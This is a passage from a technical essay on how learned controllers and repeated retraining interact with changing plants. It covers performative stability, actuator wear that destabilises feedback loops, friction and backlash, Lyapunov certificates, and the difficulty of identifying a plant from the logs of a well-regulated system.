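Let f_t be the probability density of the prediction errors in round t. One round consists of training, predicting and collecting new data, and it turns f_t into f_(t+1). In the simplest one-dimensional case

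f_t(x) = ψ_t · f_0(ψ_t · x)

which means that the errors in round t are the original errors divided by ψ_t. If ψ_t grows without limit, the errors shrink to a single point at zero. If ψ_t falls to zero, they spread without bound. The main theorem is more general and requires only that a function of this form bound the density from above. When every round applies the same rule, ψ_t is a power, a^t. With a = 1.1 the errors shrink to a tenth of their original size in about 24 rounds, and with a = 0.9 they grow tenfold in about 22.

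Shrinking errors here mean that the data consist increasingly of the model's own predictions, so they are not a sign of success. Veprikov and colleagues call this outcome a positive feedback loop and the spreading of errors a negative one. In control engineering, negative feedback instead means feedback that corrects a deviation.

The team tested the theory with simulated users who saw a prediction and then produced the next data point. When users always copied the prediction exactly, the errors collapsed. When they always used it but added large random deviations, the errors spread. When they used it one time in ten, the errors stayed about the same size. The tests covered two synthetic data sets and three linear regression models. The users' habits never changed during a run, which the team acknowledges is a strong simplification.

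Learned controllers have a protection against collapse that the house-price model lacks, because a plant's log records what the machine did next rather than what the policy predicted. The policy can influence which states the log covers, but the log still shows a worn pump's reduced flow. Collapse becomes possible when the training target itself comes from the policy. For example, if operators usually accept a controller's recommended settings and engineers train the next controller to imitate the operators, agreement between controller and operators would approach 100% whether or not the settings were good.

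### Other controllers and people who adapt

Suppose a learned controller sets the temperature of a building's chilled water while older controllers open and close valves to keep each room comfortable. The water leaves the chiller at 6 °C and returns at 12 °C. To save compressor energy, the learned controller raises the supply to 7 °C. Each litre then carries away five-sixths as much heat, so the valves open until the flow has risen by a fifth. Pump power can rise as steeply as the cube of the flow, which would be a 73% increase here. A simulator that models the chiller but keeps the valves fixed would leave out the extra pumping and overstate the energy saved.

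Protective layers can have a similar effect. For example, an engineer may put a filter between the policy and the motor to smooth jerky commands. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on the output of a trained network in their toy problem. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control. The network had learned how the plant responded without a filter, and adding one changed that response. Adding a filter once does not create a loop, but the filter becomes part of one if engineers keep retuning it to suit the policy while they retrain the policy on the results.

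Physical evidence is weaker for this path than for the other two. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) gives the example of an autonomous car that changes how pedestrians and other drivers behave. This effect is reasonable to expect, but the paper's experiments take place in a simulated grid. In a real plant, operators' habits, the weather and the equipment all change together, so it would be hard to show that the operators were reacting to the policy.

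### Retraining a worn actuator

In all of these loops, deploying a policy changes the environment, and a different policy may then work better. If engineers retrain in response, the new policy changes the environment again. Whether this process settles depends on how strongly the environment reacts to the policy, as a small invented example shows.

An actuator corrects an error x by applying the command u = −K·x, where K is the controller's gain. The next error is

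x(k+1) = x(k) + b·u(k) = (1 − b·K)·x(k)

where b is the actuator's effectiveness, equal to 1 when new. Engineers want the error to halve at every step. This requires b·K = 0.5, so the first gain is 0.5. A higher gain works the actuator harder. Suppose that running at gain K brings its effectiveness to b = 1 − c·K, where c expresses how easily commands wear it. Each retraining measures the current b and sets K to 0.5/b.

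| Retrainings so far | K if c = 0.4 | Resulting b | K if c = 0.6 | Resulting b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 0.714 | 0.571 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.733 | 0.875 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 1.053 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.725 | 1.357 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 0.724 | 2.692 | −0.615 |

With c = 0.4, the gain settles near 0.69. With c = 0.6, it keeps growing until b turns negative, which would mean that commands push the wrong way. A real actuator would more likely fail by the time b reaches zero, at a gain of about 1.67.

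A resting value must satisfy K·(1 − c·K) = 0.5, or c·K² − K + 0.5 = 0. This equation has a real solution only if c is at most 0.5, so with c = 0.6 the gain cannot settle. With c = 0.4 there are two solutions, 0.69 and 1.81. Each retraining shrinks a small deviation from 0.69 to about 38% of its size but multiplies one from 1.81 by about 2.6. A gain that starts above 1.81 therefore runs away even with the more durable actuator.

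Each retraining finds the correct gain K for the actuator as measured, but it treats b as fixed and ignores the wear that the new gain will cause. With c = 0.6, the wear law means that b·K peaks at about 0.42, when K = 0.83. An engineer who knew this law would keep K at 0.83 and accept a 42% reduction in error per step. The second round of retraining raises K above this value.

### Stable and optimal policies

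In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the general theory of predictions that change the data they predict, which they called *performative prediction*. Mandal and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning by letting both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. V(π′; π) denotes the total reward that policy π′ would earn in the environment that deploying π produces.

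A policy π is *performatively stable* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every alternative π′. No other policy does better in the environment that π produces, so retraining there gives no reason to replace it. A policy π is *performatively optimal* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every π′, so that π does at least as well as any other policy when each is evaluated in the environment it produces.

In the actuator example with c = 0.4, the gain of 0.69 is performatively stable. With c = 0.6, the gain of 0.83 is optimal but not performatively stable, because it produces an effectiveness of 0.5, for which the next retraining would choose a gain of 1. Performative stability concerns the sequence of retrainings and differs from the stability of the physical operating point.

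A stable policy can also be worse than the optimal one. Mandal and colleagues give an example with two actions. If the policy takes action A with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − ε·θ for A and 0.5 + ε·θ for action B. Always taking B is stable and averages 0.5 per step. Taking A a quarter of the time averages 0.5 + ε/8, or 0.525 when ε = 0.2, because occasional use of A raises the reward for B. Repeated retraining targets the stable policy, so it may settle on the worse of the two.

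### When does retraining converge?

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the environment reacts smoothly and weakly enough. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure* d(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Their sensitivity assumption is that when d changes, the rewards change by at most a constant ε_r times the change in d, and the transition probabilities by at most a constant ε_p times that change.

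They also subtract a penalty, (λ/2)·‖d‖², from the total reward. It discourages a policy from concentrating on a few states and actions, and it makes the retrained policy respond less sharply to changes in the environment. Convergence is certain if

λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor. The distance from the stable solution then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round.

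A comparable penalty stops the fragile actuator's gain from running away. If retraining minimises (b·K − 0.5)² + 0.1·K², it sets K = 0.5·b/(b² + 0.1), and with c = 0.6 the gain settles near 0.64. The error then falls by a little under 40% per step, compared with the 50% the engineers wanted and the 42% they could have achieved.

The proven condition is far too strict to use as a design rule. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed rewards and a sensitivity ε_p of only 0.001, the formula requires λ to exceed 60 million. A penalty of that size would swamp the reward, since the total discounted reward is at most 10 when each step gives at most 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well converge with a much smaller penalty, as it does for the actuator, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence in that case.

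The result is also hard to apply to machines because it assumes finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a joint angle varies continuously. When the learner has only logged data, the proof also requires the log to cover the states and actions that the best policy would use. A plant that stays at its operating point may not produce such a log.

### Plants that change gradually

The basic theory assumes that the environment responds immediately and fully to each new policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models each round's environment as depending on the previous environment as well as the current policy. It assumes that the dependence on the previous environment is weaker than one-for-one, so two copies of a plant that start in different conditions become more alike with every round under the same policy.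 A fixed policy therefore leads to the same limiting plant from any starting condition.

Heat behaves this way, because a cold gearbox and a warm one doing the same work approach the same temperature. Wear generally does not, because a new gearbox and a worn one doing the same work remain different and both keep deteriorating. The assumption could hold approximately for a machine whose parts technicians replace on a fixed schedule, since its average condition over a service interval would then depend mainly on how the policy uses it. The formula b = 1 − c·K in the actuator example needs the same interpretation, because unless the actuator is serviced or its wear levels off, even a constant gain would eventually wear it out.

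Rank and colleagues compare three retraining schedules. Repeated retraining updates the policy every round. Delayed retraining runs the same policy for k rounds, then retrains on data from the last round only, when the environment has had time to adjust. It requires fewer retrainings and can work with a smaller penalty when the environment reacts weakly to the policy, though it may take more rounds overall. Their new method, mixed delayed retraining, also waits k rounds but uses data from all of them, and each round contributes v times as many samples as the one before. With k = 3 and v = 1.1, the rounds supply about 30%, 33% and 37% of the data.

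The schedules were tested in a simulated grid where one agent proposes moves and a second overrides some of them. The second agent gradually adjusts its overrides in response to the first, as an operator or a safety layer might. Across 20 trials, the mixed method approached a steady policy fastest, whether the second agent adjusted quickly or slowly.

For machines, older data is useful while the plant still resembles the one that produced it, but a repair or recalibration can suddenly make that data misleading. Waiting longer between retrainings also doesn't help when the loop has no resting point, as with c = 0.6, where the actuator equation has no solution.

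### Linear control systems

Cai, Han and Cao (2024), in *Performative Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, bring the theory closer to ordinary control engineering, with states and commands that vary continuously. Their plant follows

x(t+1) = A_t·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t)

where w is a random disturbance. The matrix A_t describes how the plant moves without any command, and B describes the effect of commands. The policy influences the plant through A_t = A + Δ_t, where the probability distribution of the change Δ_t depends on the policy. The command combines a fixed feedback term, −K·x, with a weighted sum of recent disturbances, and retraining adjusts only the weights.

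Each time step has its own sensitivity ε_t, which limits how much the distribution of Δ_t can shift when the weights change. A change at an early step affects every later state, so early sensitivities count more heavily. A unique performatively stable controller exists, and retraining converges to it, if the weighted sum of the sensitivities stays below a threshold set by how sharply the cost rises away from its minimum.

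The stability of the plant determines how strict this condition is. For strongly stable dynamics, the condition holds if the plain sum of the sensitivities is small. For unstable dynamics, each sensitivity must stay below a limit proportional to 1/(ζ^(T−t) − 1), where T is the length of the run and ζ > 1 is a lower bound on the size of A_t. With ζ = 1.1 and T = 60, the limit at the first step is about 3,000 times tighter than at the last.

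Cai and colleagues simulated an investor who trades ten stocks over 60 days and whose decisions affect prices. They varied the order in which one set of sensitivities to the investor's policy occurred. When the dynamics were stable, the order hardly mattered and every run converged. When the dynamics were unstable, retraining diverged if the sensitivities were in descending or random order, and ascending order gave much lower costs. This may be mildly encouraging for wear, because damage builds up with use, so a policy's influence on the hardware should be smallest at the beginning of a run.

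However, the model does not cover the actuator example, because it holds B fixed and a worn actuator changes B. Cai and colleagues leave a policy-dependent B to future research, because the effect of the policy's weights could then become nonlinear. They also assume that the changes Δ_t average zero and are independent from one step to the next, whereas friction from wear mostly rises and carries over. They note that one can absorb a non-zero average into A and choose a new feedback gain to match, but this requires knowing the average, which a machine without a wear sensor does not provide.

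### Can mixing policies make retraining settle?

Retraining can make a policy cycle as well as run away. Suppose a plant has two identical pumps that lose efficiency with use, and technicians restore both every spring. If the policy runs only the first pump, that pump is worn by the end of the year. The second pump then measures as more efficient, so next year's policy runs only that one, and the year after that the policy switches back. A policy that split the work equally would wear both pumps equally, so retraining would have no reason to change it, but a procedure that always picks the better pump never reaches that policy.

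Randomising is a general remedy of this kind. For prediction problems, Farina and Perdomo showed in 2026 that a learner who chooses at random among several models can always reach performative stability on average, however abruptly the environment reacts. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Mandal shows that this guarantee does not carry over to reinforcement learning. The paper constructs an environment in which every mixture of policies remains unstable by more than a fixed amount.

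A simple case of the construction has two successive stages, with two possible actions at each. In environment A, action 1 is safe and action 2 ends the run; environment B reverses this. The policy earns a reward only if it survives both stages, and the environment becomes whichever of A and B is worse for the deployed policy.

If the policy takes action 1 with probability y at the first stage and z at the second, it survives with probability y·z in environment A and (1 − y)·(1 − z) in environment B. The product of these probabilities is y(1 − y)·z(1 − z), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. Every policy therefore survives at most a quarter of the time in the environment it brings about. But any mixture of policies produces either A or B at least half the time. If it is A, the fixed policy "always action 1" would have survived all of those runs, and if it is B, "always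 action 2" would have. Some fixed policy would therefore have survived at least half the time, so it appears at least twice as good as the mixture, and the learner always has a reason to switch when it retrains. Once it switches, the environment reacts and the advantage disappears.

Mandal proves that a weaker property, *local* stability, can be reached in any environment, even one that reacts discontinuously. Testing for it means evaluating changes to the policy only in the states that the deployed policies already visit. Suppose the learner chooses its action by coin toss at each stage and meets the two environments equally often. Fixing only the first action at 1 raises the chance of survival to one half in environment A and lowers it to zero in environment B, so the average remains a quarter. Only changing both stages together would appear to help. An algorithm can reach local stability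 by gradually shifting probability towards the actions with higher estimated rewards.

For full stability, Mandal also assumes that every environment the policies can produce lies within a distance ε_P of some reference environment. The same kind of algorithm then comes within about γ·ε_P/(1 − γ)³ of stability. Such a limit is plausible for a maintained machine, since technicians replace a gearbox before its friction has tripled. But the guarantee is weak for long tasks. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, and the bound falls below 100 only if ε_P is less than about 0.0001.

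The two-stage environment switches abruptly to whatever hurts the deployed policy most. Friction does not behave like that, but an operator who overrides a controller whenever it tries something new might come closer. Mandal's mixtures draw one policy at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to that policy alone. Mandal leaves aside environments that respond to the mixture as a whole, so neither the guarantee nor the counterexample covers a gearbox that several policies take turns driving, because its wear depends on its total use under all of them.

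## Why can wear unsettle a system that was stable at its operating point?

Retraining is not needed for a loop to become unstable. Wear alone can destabilise a loop whose policy is frozen.

### Stability near the operating point

Close to an operating point, a smooth closed loop behaves almost like a linear one. If e(k) is the deviation from the operating point at step k, then

e(k+1) ≈ Φ·e(k), where Φ = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)·(∂π/∂x)

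Engineers call this approximation *linearisation*, and Φ is the closed-loop *Jacobian*. The first term of Φ describes how the plant changes a deviation when the command stays the same. The second describes the correction, which is how sharply the policy's command responds to the deviation multiplied by how strongly the command moves the plant.

With a single state, Φ is a number, and k steps multiply a deviation by Φ^k. The deviation dies out if Φ lies between −1 and 1. With several states, Φ is a matrix, and its *eigenvalues* determine whether deviations die out. Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a pattern of deviation that the loop multiplies by λ at every step. If λ is a complex number, the pattern oscillates while its size changes by the factor |λ| per step. The operating point is asymptotically stable if every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle of the complex plane, where |λ| < 1. If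 any eigenvalue lies outside the circle, some small deviations grow.

Training fixes the policy's slope, ∂π/∂x, at each state. Wear changes the two derivatives of f, and the eigenvalues move with them, usually gradually.

### A weakening actuator

Consider an invented plant

x(k+1) = 1.05·x(k) + b·u(k)

where x is the deviation from the target and b is the actuator's effectiveness. Without a command, the deviation grows by 5% per step, much as an arm balanced upright tips further and further. Suppose training produced the policy u = −0.15·x. Each step then multiplies the deviation by 1.05 − 0.15·b.

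This factor is 0.90 for a new actuator and 0.975 when b has fallen to 0.5. The loop is stable at both values, but the worn loop takes about four times as long to recover from a disturbance. A constant push d, such as a small error in the assumed weight, moves the resting point to d/(1 − factor), which is 10d for the new actuator and 40d for the worn one. Random noise at every step gives the state a variance of 1/(1 − factor²) times the noise variance.

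| b | Closed-loop factor | Steps to halve a deviation | Displacement by a push d | Variance of x ÷ noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 6.6 | 10d | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.938 | 10.7 | 16d | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.975 | 27 | 40d | 20.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.990 | 69 | 100d | 50.3 |
| 0.35 | 0.9975 | 277 | 400d | 200 |
| 1/3 | 1.000 | Never | No resting point | Unlimited |

Below b = 1/3 the loop is unstable. At b = 0.3, a deviation doubles about every 139 steps.

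The frozen policy encounters a wider spread of states long before the loop becomes unstable. Suppose its training data came from the new actuator and covered three standard deviations on either side of the target. If the noise is normally distributed, the state falls outside this range about once in 370 steps with the new actuator, once in eight at b = 0.5, and once in three at b = 0.4. At both values of b, the loop is still stable and the average deviation is still zero.

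The linear policy in this example gives a sensible command at any distance, but a neural network has learned its commands from the familiar range, and beyond it the slope may be too shallow, too steep or of the wrong sign. A change in the dynamics also changes which states the system visits, and this second change may do harm sooner. Tests on a real robot arm fit this order of events, though they concern the move from simulator to hardware, not wear. *Tune to Learn* (2026) attributes the arm's errors in reaching tasks mainly to states outside the training distribution, not to instability in the low-level motor controller. The evidence is a correlation between the two kinds of error.

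A weak actuator can make a plant unstable only if the plant is already unstable without control. If the 1.05 in the example were 0.95, the factor would be 0.95, still below 1, even if the actuator did nothing. An arm that hangs down and many cooling plants are stable without control, so a loss of actuator effectiveness makes them slow and inaccurate but not unstable.

### A repair that starts an oscillation

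A plant that is safe from a weak actuator can still become unstable when a command has too much effect. Delay is the usual reason. Suppose a controller adjusts a chiller using a temperature reading that is one step old:

x(k+1) = x(k) − g·x(k−1)

Here g is the policy's gain multiplied by the plant's response to a command. The eigenvalues satisfy λ² − λ + g = 0. When g exceeds 1/4, they are a complex pair of magnitude √g, so the temperature oscillates, and the oscillation dies out only if g is below 1.

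Suppose engineers last retrained the policy when fouling had cut the plant's response by a third, and the retrained loop has g = 0.7. After a disturbance, the temperature swings back and forth about once every seven steps, and each full swing is 30% as large as the one before. Cleaning restores the lost response and raises g to 1.05. If the temperature starts one degree too high, its next peaks are 1.10 degrees too low, 1.21 too high, 1.32 too low and 1.45 too high. In a real plant, the valves would eventually reach their limits and the swings would settle at a fixed size.

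An operator could not foresee this instability from the resting point. A constant push d displaces this plant by d/g, so the cleaning reduces the displacement from 1.4d to 0.95d while making the loop unstable. The two examples therefore need different warning signs. In the first, the eigenvalue approaches 1 and offsets become very large. In the second, the eigenvalues cross the unit circle as a complex pair, and an operator can detect this only from the size and persistence of the oscillation.

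### Friction and backlash near rest

Linearisation requires a smooth plant, but friction reverses direction abruptly as the speed passes through zero. *Stick-slip and convergence of feedback-controlled systems with Coulomb friction* (Ruderman, 2020) analyses a mass that feedback pushes toward a target with a force proportional to the error. The mass can come to rest anywhere within Fc/Kp of the target, where Fc is the friction and Kp the force per unit of error, because the correction there is too weak to overcome friction. If a policy for the level arm commands 10 newton-metres per radian and friction is 0.3 newton-metres, the arm can stop up to 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) from level, and doubling the friction doubles this maximum error.

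Engineers usually remove such an error with *integral action*, which adds a command proportional to the accumulated error. This command grows until the arm breaks free. Suppose the arm is stuck 0.02 radians from level. The proportional part supplies 0.2 newton-metres, and the integral part starts at zero and grows by 0.1 newton-metres per second. The arm moves after one second if friction is 0.3 newton-metres, but after four seconds if wear has raised friction to 0.6. It then sticks again somewhere else. Ruderman proves that a system of this kind approaches its target through *stick-slip* cycles like this, usually infinitely many.

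These cycles can still shrink toward zero. In *Global asymptotic stability of a PID control system with Coulomb friction*, Bisoffi, Da Lio and colleagues (2016) prove that the position converges to the target from any starting state if friction is equally strong at rest and in motion and the loop would be stable without it. A lasting oscillation, called *hunting*, arises when static friction exceeds moving friction. The torque built up to free the arm is then larger than what is needed to keep it moving, and the surplus carries the arm past the target. Wear that raises static friction more than moving friction could therefore turn slow convergence into a permanent oscillation.

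Reinforcement learning often produces policies without integral action. *Adviser-Actor-Critic* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) treats steady error as a common weakness of such policies in precise tasks. According to the paper, adding the accumulated error to a policy's inputs can reduce steady error but may cause overshoot and oscillation. Its alternative uses a conventional controller to adjust the target given to the policy. If a robot arm meant to hold level settles one degree low, the controller raises the target above level. The combination is stable if the integral gain stays below the product of two terms, both of which include coefficients of the machine's motion. Wear can change these coefficients, so a gain that satisfies the condition on a new machine may violate it on a worn one.

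Friction can also keep a badly tuned loop stable. In one of Ruderman's simulations, a small amount of friction stops an oscillation that would otherwise grow. This works only for moderate swings, because friction removes energy in proportion to the size of a swing, while the unstable loop adds energy in proportion to the square of that size. Fresh grease could therefore start an oscillation by reducing the friction that had suppressed it.

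Backlash causes oscillation in another way. An arm balanced upright tips while the motor crosses the gap between the gear teeth. The motor then strikes the next tooth, and the arm swings through vertical and tips the other way. *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) lists lost motion and such unwanted cycles among the effects of backlash, which it links to progressive wear. If the loop is linear apart from the gap, doubling the gap doubles the size of the cycle.

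### How errors in the policy displace the plant

The examples so far assume a policy that suited the plant when it was new. A trained network also has errors of its own, and Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, works out how far they displace the machine. The paper considers a network that adds a correction to a conventional controller. Let θ̃ be the difference between the network's weights and the best weights for the task, and let Λ = (∂f/∂u)·(∂π/∂θ) be the immediate effect of the weights on the next state. The trajectory then shifts by about

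Δx ≈ (I − Φ)⁻¹·Λ·θ̃

The inverse equals I + Φ + Φ² + …, which sums the effects of an error that recurs at every step. In the balancing example it is 10 for the new actuator and 40 at b = 0.5, the same factors as for a constant push. If the policy's command is always 0.1 too high, the new machine rests 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit from the target. The worn machine rests 0.05 × 40 = 2 units away, because the weaker actuator halves the immediate effect of the error but the factor is four times as large.

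At the best operating point the loss is at a minimum, so its slope is zero, and the shift raises the loss by about ½·Δxᵀ·H·Δx, where H, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes its curvature. Doubling the shift quadruples this increase. Early wear is hard to see in a record of performance because a very small shift barely raises the loss.

A network has far more weights than commands, so some errors in the weights leave its commands unchanged and make Λ·θ̃ zero. Wear can enlarge θ̃ even while the weights stay frozen, because the best weights for a worn plant differ from those for a new one.

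Lippi describes the result as local. It holds for small errors and assumes that the conventional controller keeps every eigenvalue inside the unit circle. The formula therefore gives the size of a displacement in a stable loop but cannot predict when the loop will become unstable. In Lippi's simulation, some frozen networks diverged after leaving the region where the approximation holds.

### What a Lyapunov function proves

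Linearisation describes small deviations from the operating point. A *Lyapunov function* V can prove that the machine also recovers from large ones. V is zero at the operating point, positive everywhere else in some region, and falls along every path the loop takes in that region. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) restates the classical result that the operating point is asymptotically stable if such a function exists. Since V can only fall, a loop that starts where V is at most c can never reach a state where V exceeds c. The set of starting states from which the loop returns to the operating point is the *region of attraction*, and a Lyapunov function identifies part of it.

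Wear can shrink this region while the eigenvalues still indicate stability. Suppose the actuator in the balancing example accepts commands only between −1 and 1. Far from the target, the command stays at its limit, and the deviation falls only if 0.05·|x| is less than b. The machine can therefore recover from up to 20 units away when new, but from only 10 at b = 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the state's standard deviation also grows, from 2.3 to at least 4.5. The distance from the target to the edge of the region therefore falls from nearly nine standard deviations to little more than two. The closed-loop factor, at 0.975, is still below 1, but ordinary noise would soon push the machine too far to recover.

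The proof that V falls uses the plant's equation at every state in the region, so it covers only that equation. A plant with different friction needs a new proof, unless the old one left enough margin. In the example without a command limit, with V = |x|, V falls by 0.1·|x| per step when the actuator is new. If the actuator's effectiveness drops by Δb, the next deviation is larger by 0.15·Δb·|x|. This cancels the decrease in V when Δb is 2/3, which gives the same limit as before, b = 1/3.

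Stability proofs for learned models rely on similar margins to cover the real system. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, who trained a network to imitate unknown dynamics and proved stability for the network. They extended the proof to the real system using Lipschitz bounds, which limit how quickly a function can change. Such a proof remains valid while the system stays within the allowed distance of the model, and wear moves the system further from the model.

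Many recent certificates don't need this step because they take the dynamics as known. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together, then uses mixed-integer optimisation to check the conditions over a continuous region, not only at sampled states. The check is exhaustive for the equations used, but those equations stay the same as the physical system wears.

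### Certificates that allow for change

A stability proof can account for wear by covering a range of plants. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) do this in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* for a simulated pendulum balanced upright. Their certificate holds as long as the torque reaching the pendulum stays within 25% of the commanded torque, even if the difference varies from moment to moment. It therefore covers any actuator effectiveness from 0.75 to 1.25 without requiring anyone to measure the current value.

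During training, a program searches for states and disturbances that violate the conditions and adjusts both networks to remove the violations. A separate verifier then checks the result. The final certificate covers an area of 8.1 in the plane of angle and angular speed, compared with 0.80 for an older method. Requiring stability for every plant in the range reduces the certified area. Before any training, the same controller and Lyapunov function had a certified area of 6.0 under this requirement, and 8.2 in a separate experiment with a bounded disturbance and no uncertainty about the actuator. The guarantee does not cover an actuator that has lost 30% of its effectiveness, though the system may well still be stable.

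A controller that receives the changing parameter as an input can cover a wider range. Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, train a policy π(x, θ) and a Lyapunov function V(x, θ) for a pendulum whose actuator effectiveness θ varies between 0.2 and 1. V now changes for two reasons, because the state moves and because θ does:

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x)·(dx/dt) + (∂V/∂θ)·(dθ/dt)

The sum has to be negative, so the method needs a limit on how fast θ can change, here 0.1 per second. Wear changes θ far more slowly than that. The method also requires the controller to have the value of θ at every moment, which is harder to achieve on a worn machine because few machines have a sensor for it.

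The evidence is also weaker than a proof. A search for violations inside the estimated region of attraction produced a million test points, and about 1% of them broke the condition. The pendulum still reached its target in all of a million simulated runs with θ moving up and down between 0.2 and 1.

Another kind of proof bounds the error instead of eliminating it. In *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, Yonezawa, Yonezawa and Kajiwara (2026) add a learned command to a conventional controller's command. They prove that the state ends up in a region around the operating point whose size depends on the largest outside disturbance, the largest learned command, and the largest mismatch between model and machine. The learned part can enlarge this region but, whatever its weights, cannot destabilise the loop.

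The proof assumes that the mismatch stays below a fixed limit. This is reasonable for backlash, where the width of the gap limits the missing force, but less so for a weakened actuator, where the error grows with the command and hence with the deviation. In the balancing example at b = 0.3, the mismatch stays below a limit only if x does, which is what the proof is meant to establish.

### Keeping a controller near its data

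A learned controller is least reliable in unfamiliar states, so engineers could try to keep the machine out of them. The simplest rule permits a command only if the training data contain enough similar cases. Under this rule, the machine can still reach a familiar state from which every available command leads to an unfamiliar one.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, look further ahead. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and command a. A Lyapunov density model is a function G with two properties:

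- G(s, a) is at least −log P(s, a), so G is high wherever data are scarce.
- After command a in state s, some next command always exists for which G is no higher than before.

If G starts at or below −log c, the machine can therefore run indefinitely without reaching a combination of state and command whose data density is below c. The least restrictive such function equals the worst data scarcity the machine will encounter if it chooses its later commands to keep that worst case as mild as possible. The team computes this function by a repeated update, much as reinforcement learning estimates future rewards.

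They tested the method in simulation on a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. The results depended heavily on the limit set by c. With a loose limit, the hopper acted on bad predictions and fell over. With a strict limit, it stayed near its data by standing still and did not reach its goal. With an intermediate limit, it hopped to the goal.

The region in which the plant can stay near dense data also depends on how the data were collected. For a plant that spirals away from its target without control, this region is tiny if the data come from random commands, and it covers most of the dense region if they come from a noisy but stabilising controller.

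Kang and colleagues assume that the dynamics and the data distribution are fixed, but wear changes the dynamics. A command that used to keep the machine in familiar states may no longer do so. Familiarity also no longer indicates accuracy. In the balancing example, the data recorded when the actuator was new contain many cases with x near 2 and u near −0.3, after which x falls to 1.8. At b = 0.5, the same command brings x only to 1.95. G is low at this point because data are plentiful, but all of those data predate the wear. A density model can limit the change in visited states that wear causes, but it cannot detect or correct the change in dynamics.

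### How much drift does feedback absorb?

Engineers can fairly object to all of these examples that feedback exists to cope with an imperfectly known plant, and usually does. In the balancing example, reducing b from 1 to 0.9 increases the spread of x by only 8%. Even with a one-step delay, the loop x(k+1) = 1.05·x(k) − b·K·x(k−1) is stable whenever b·K lies between 0.05 and 1. A policy with a gain K of 0.22 would tolerate a fall or a rise in b by a factor of about 4.5, and few actuators change that much without somebody noticing. Similarly, Bisoffi and colleagues prove that a small excess of static friction degrades the response gradually and does not cause a sudden failure.

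Measurements from the powertrain study support this reply. Yonezawa and colleagues built a bench with three masses, a linear motor and an adjustable gap that imitates gear backlash. They expected its damping to have drifted from the nominal values, partly through ageing, and they transferred policies from the simulator without further tuning. The combined controller reduced the tracking error to 32% of its uncontrolled value with a gap of 5 millimetres, and again with a gap of 7.5 millimetres. However, the second test also used a different target motion, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gap, and the simulated training had included gaps of up to 7.5 millimetres. The learned policy alone left a steady error, probably from friction that the simulator lacked, while the combined controller had integral action to remove it.

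In their simulations, the conventional controller alone handled moderate parameter changes better than its combination with the learned controller did, but it handled several large changes at once much worse. When masses, damping and backlash were drawn at random from within 50% of their nominal values, the conventional controller had the lowest average error, 0.65 compared with 0.70 for the combination. When every parameter was at one end of its range, the conventional controller's error rose to 1.67 and the combination's to 1.09.

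How much drift a loop can tolerate depends on its margins. The actuator needs torque in reserve, since a command already at its limit cannot increase to correct a growing error. The policy's gain must be well away from both ends of the stable range. Raising the gain protects against a weak actuator but brings a delayed loop closer to oscillation. The jerky policies that Mysore and colleagues measured, whose commands change sharply with small changes in state, may already be near the upper end of the stable range. Integral action removes the offset from a constant push at any value of b for which the loop is stable.

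None of this helps with a drifting sensor, because feedback corrects the reading and not the machine's true state.

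## Why does a steady system give a learner so little to learn from?

When wear has used up a control loop's margins, engineers need an up-to-date model of the plant before they can choose a better policy. Estimating that model from the plant's inputs and outputs is called *system identification*, and the most convenient data are the logs of the running machine. A good controller makes those logs less useful because it keeps the machine near one state and responds to a given deviation with the same command every time. In *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, Galatolo and Lippi (2026) note that successful regulation can remove the variation an algorithm needs to tell one set of controller parameters from another. Lippi calls this the "Identifiability Trap".

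### One equation for two unknowns

The balancing plant from the last section follows x(k+1) = a·x(k) + b·u(k) plus random noise, with a = 1.05 and b = 1 when new. Its frozen policy is u = −0.15·x. Substituting the policy into the plant gives

x(k+1) = (a − 0.15·b)·x(k) + noise

A long log therefore determines the factor a − 0.15·b very precisely, but neither a nor b separately. The factor is 0.90 for the new machine. Suppose wear halves the actuator's effectiveness, b, to 0.5, while rising friction slows the plant's own motion and lowers a to 0.975. The factor is still 0.90, so no analysis of the log could distinguish this worn machine from a new one. The difference would appear only when a command reached its limit or somebody changed the gain.

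If only b halves, the factor rises to 0.975, so engineers can see that something has changed. But a healthy actuator with a more unstable load (a = 1.125, b = 1) fits the log equally well. Engineers who believed the load had changed would raise the gain from 0.15 to 0.225 to bring the factor back to 0.90. On the real machine, the factor would fall only to 0.94, because the weak actuator needs a gain of 0.30.

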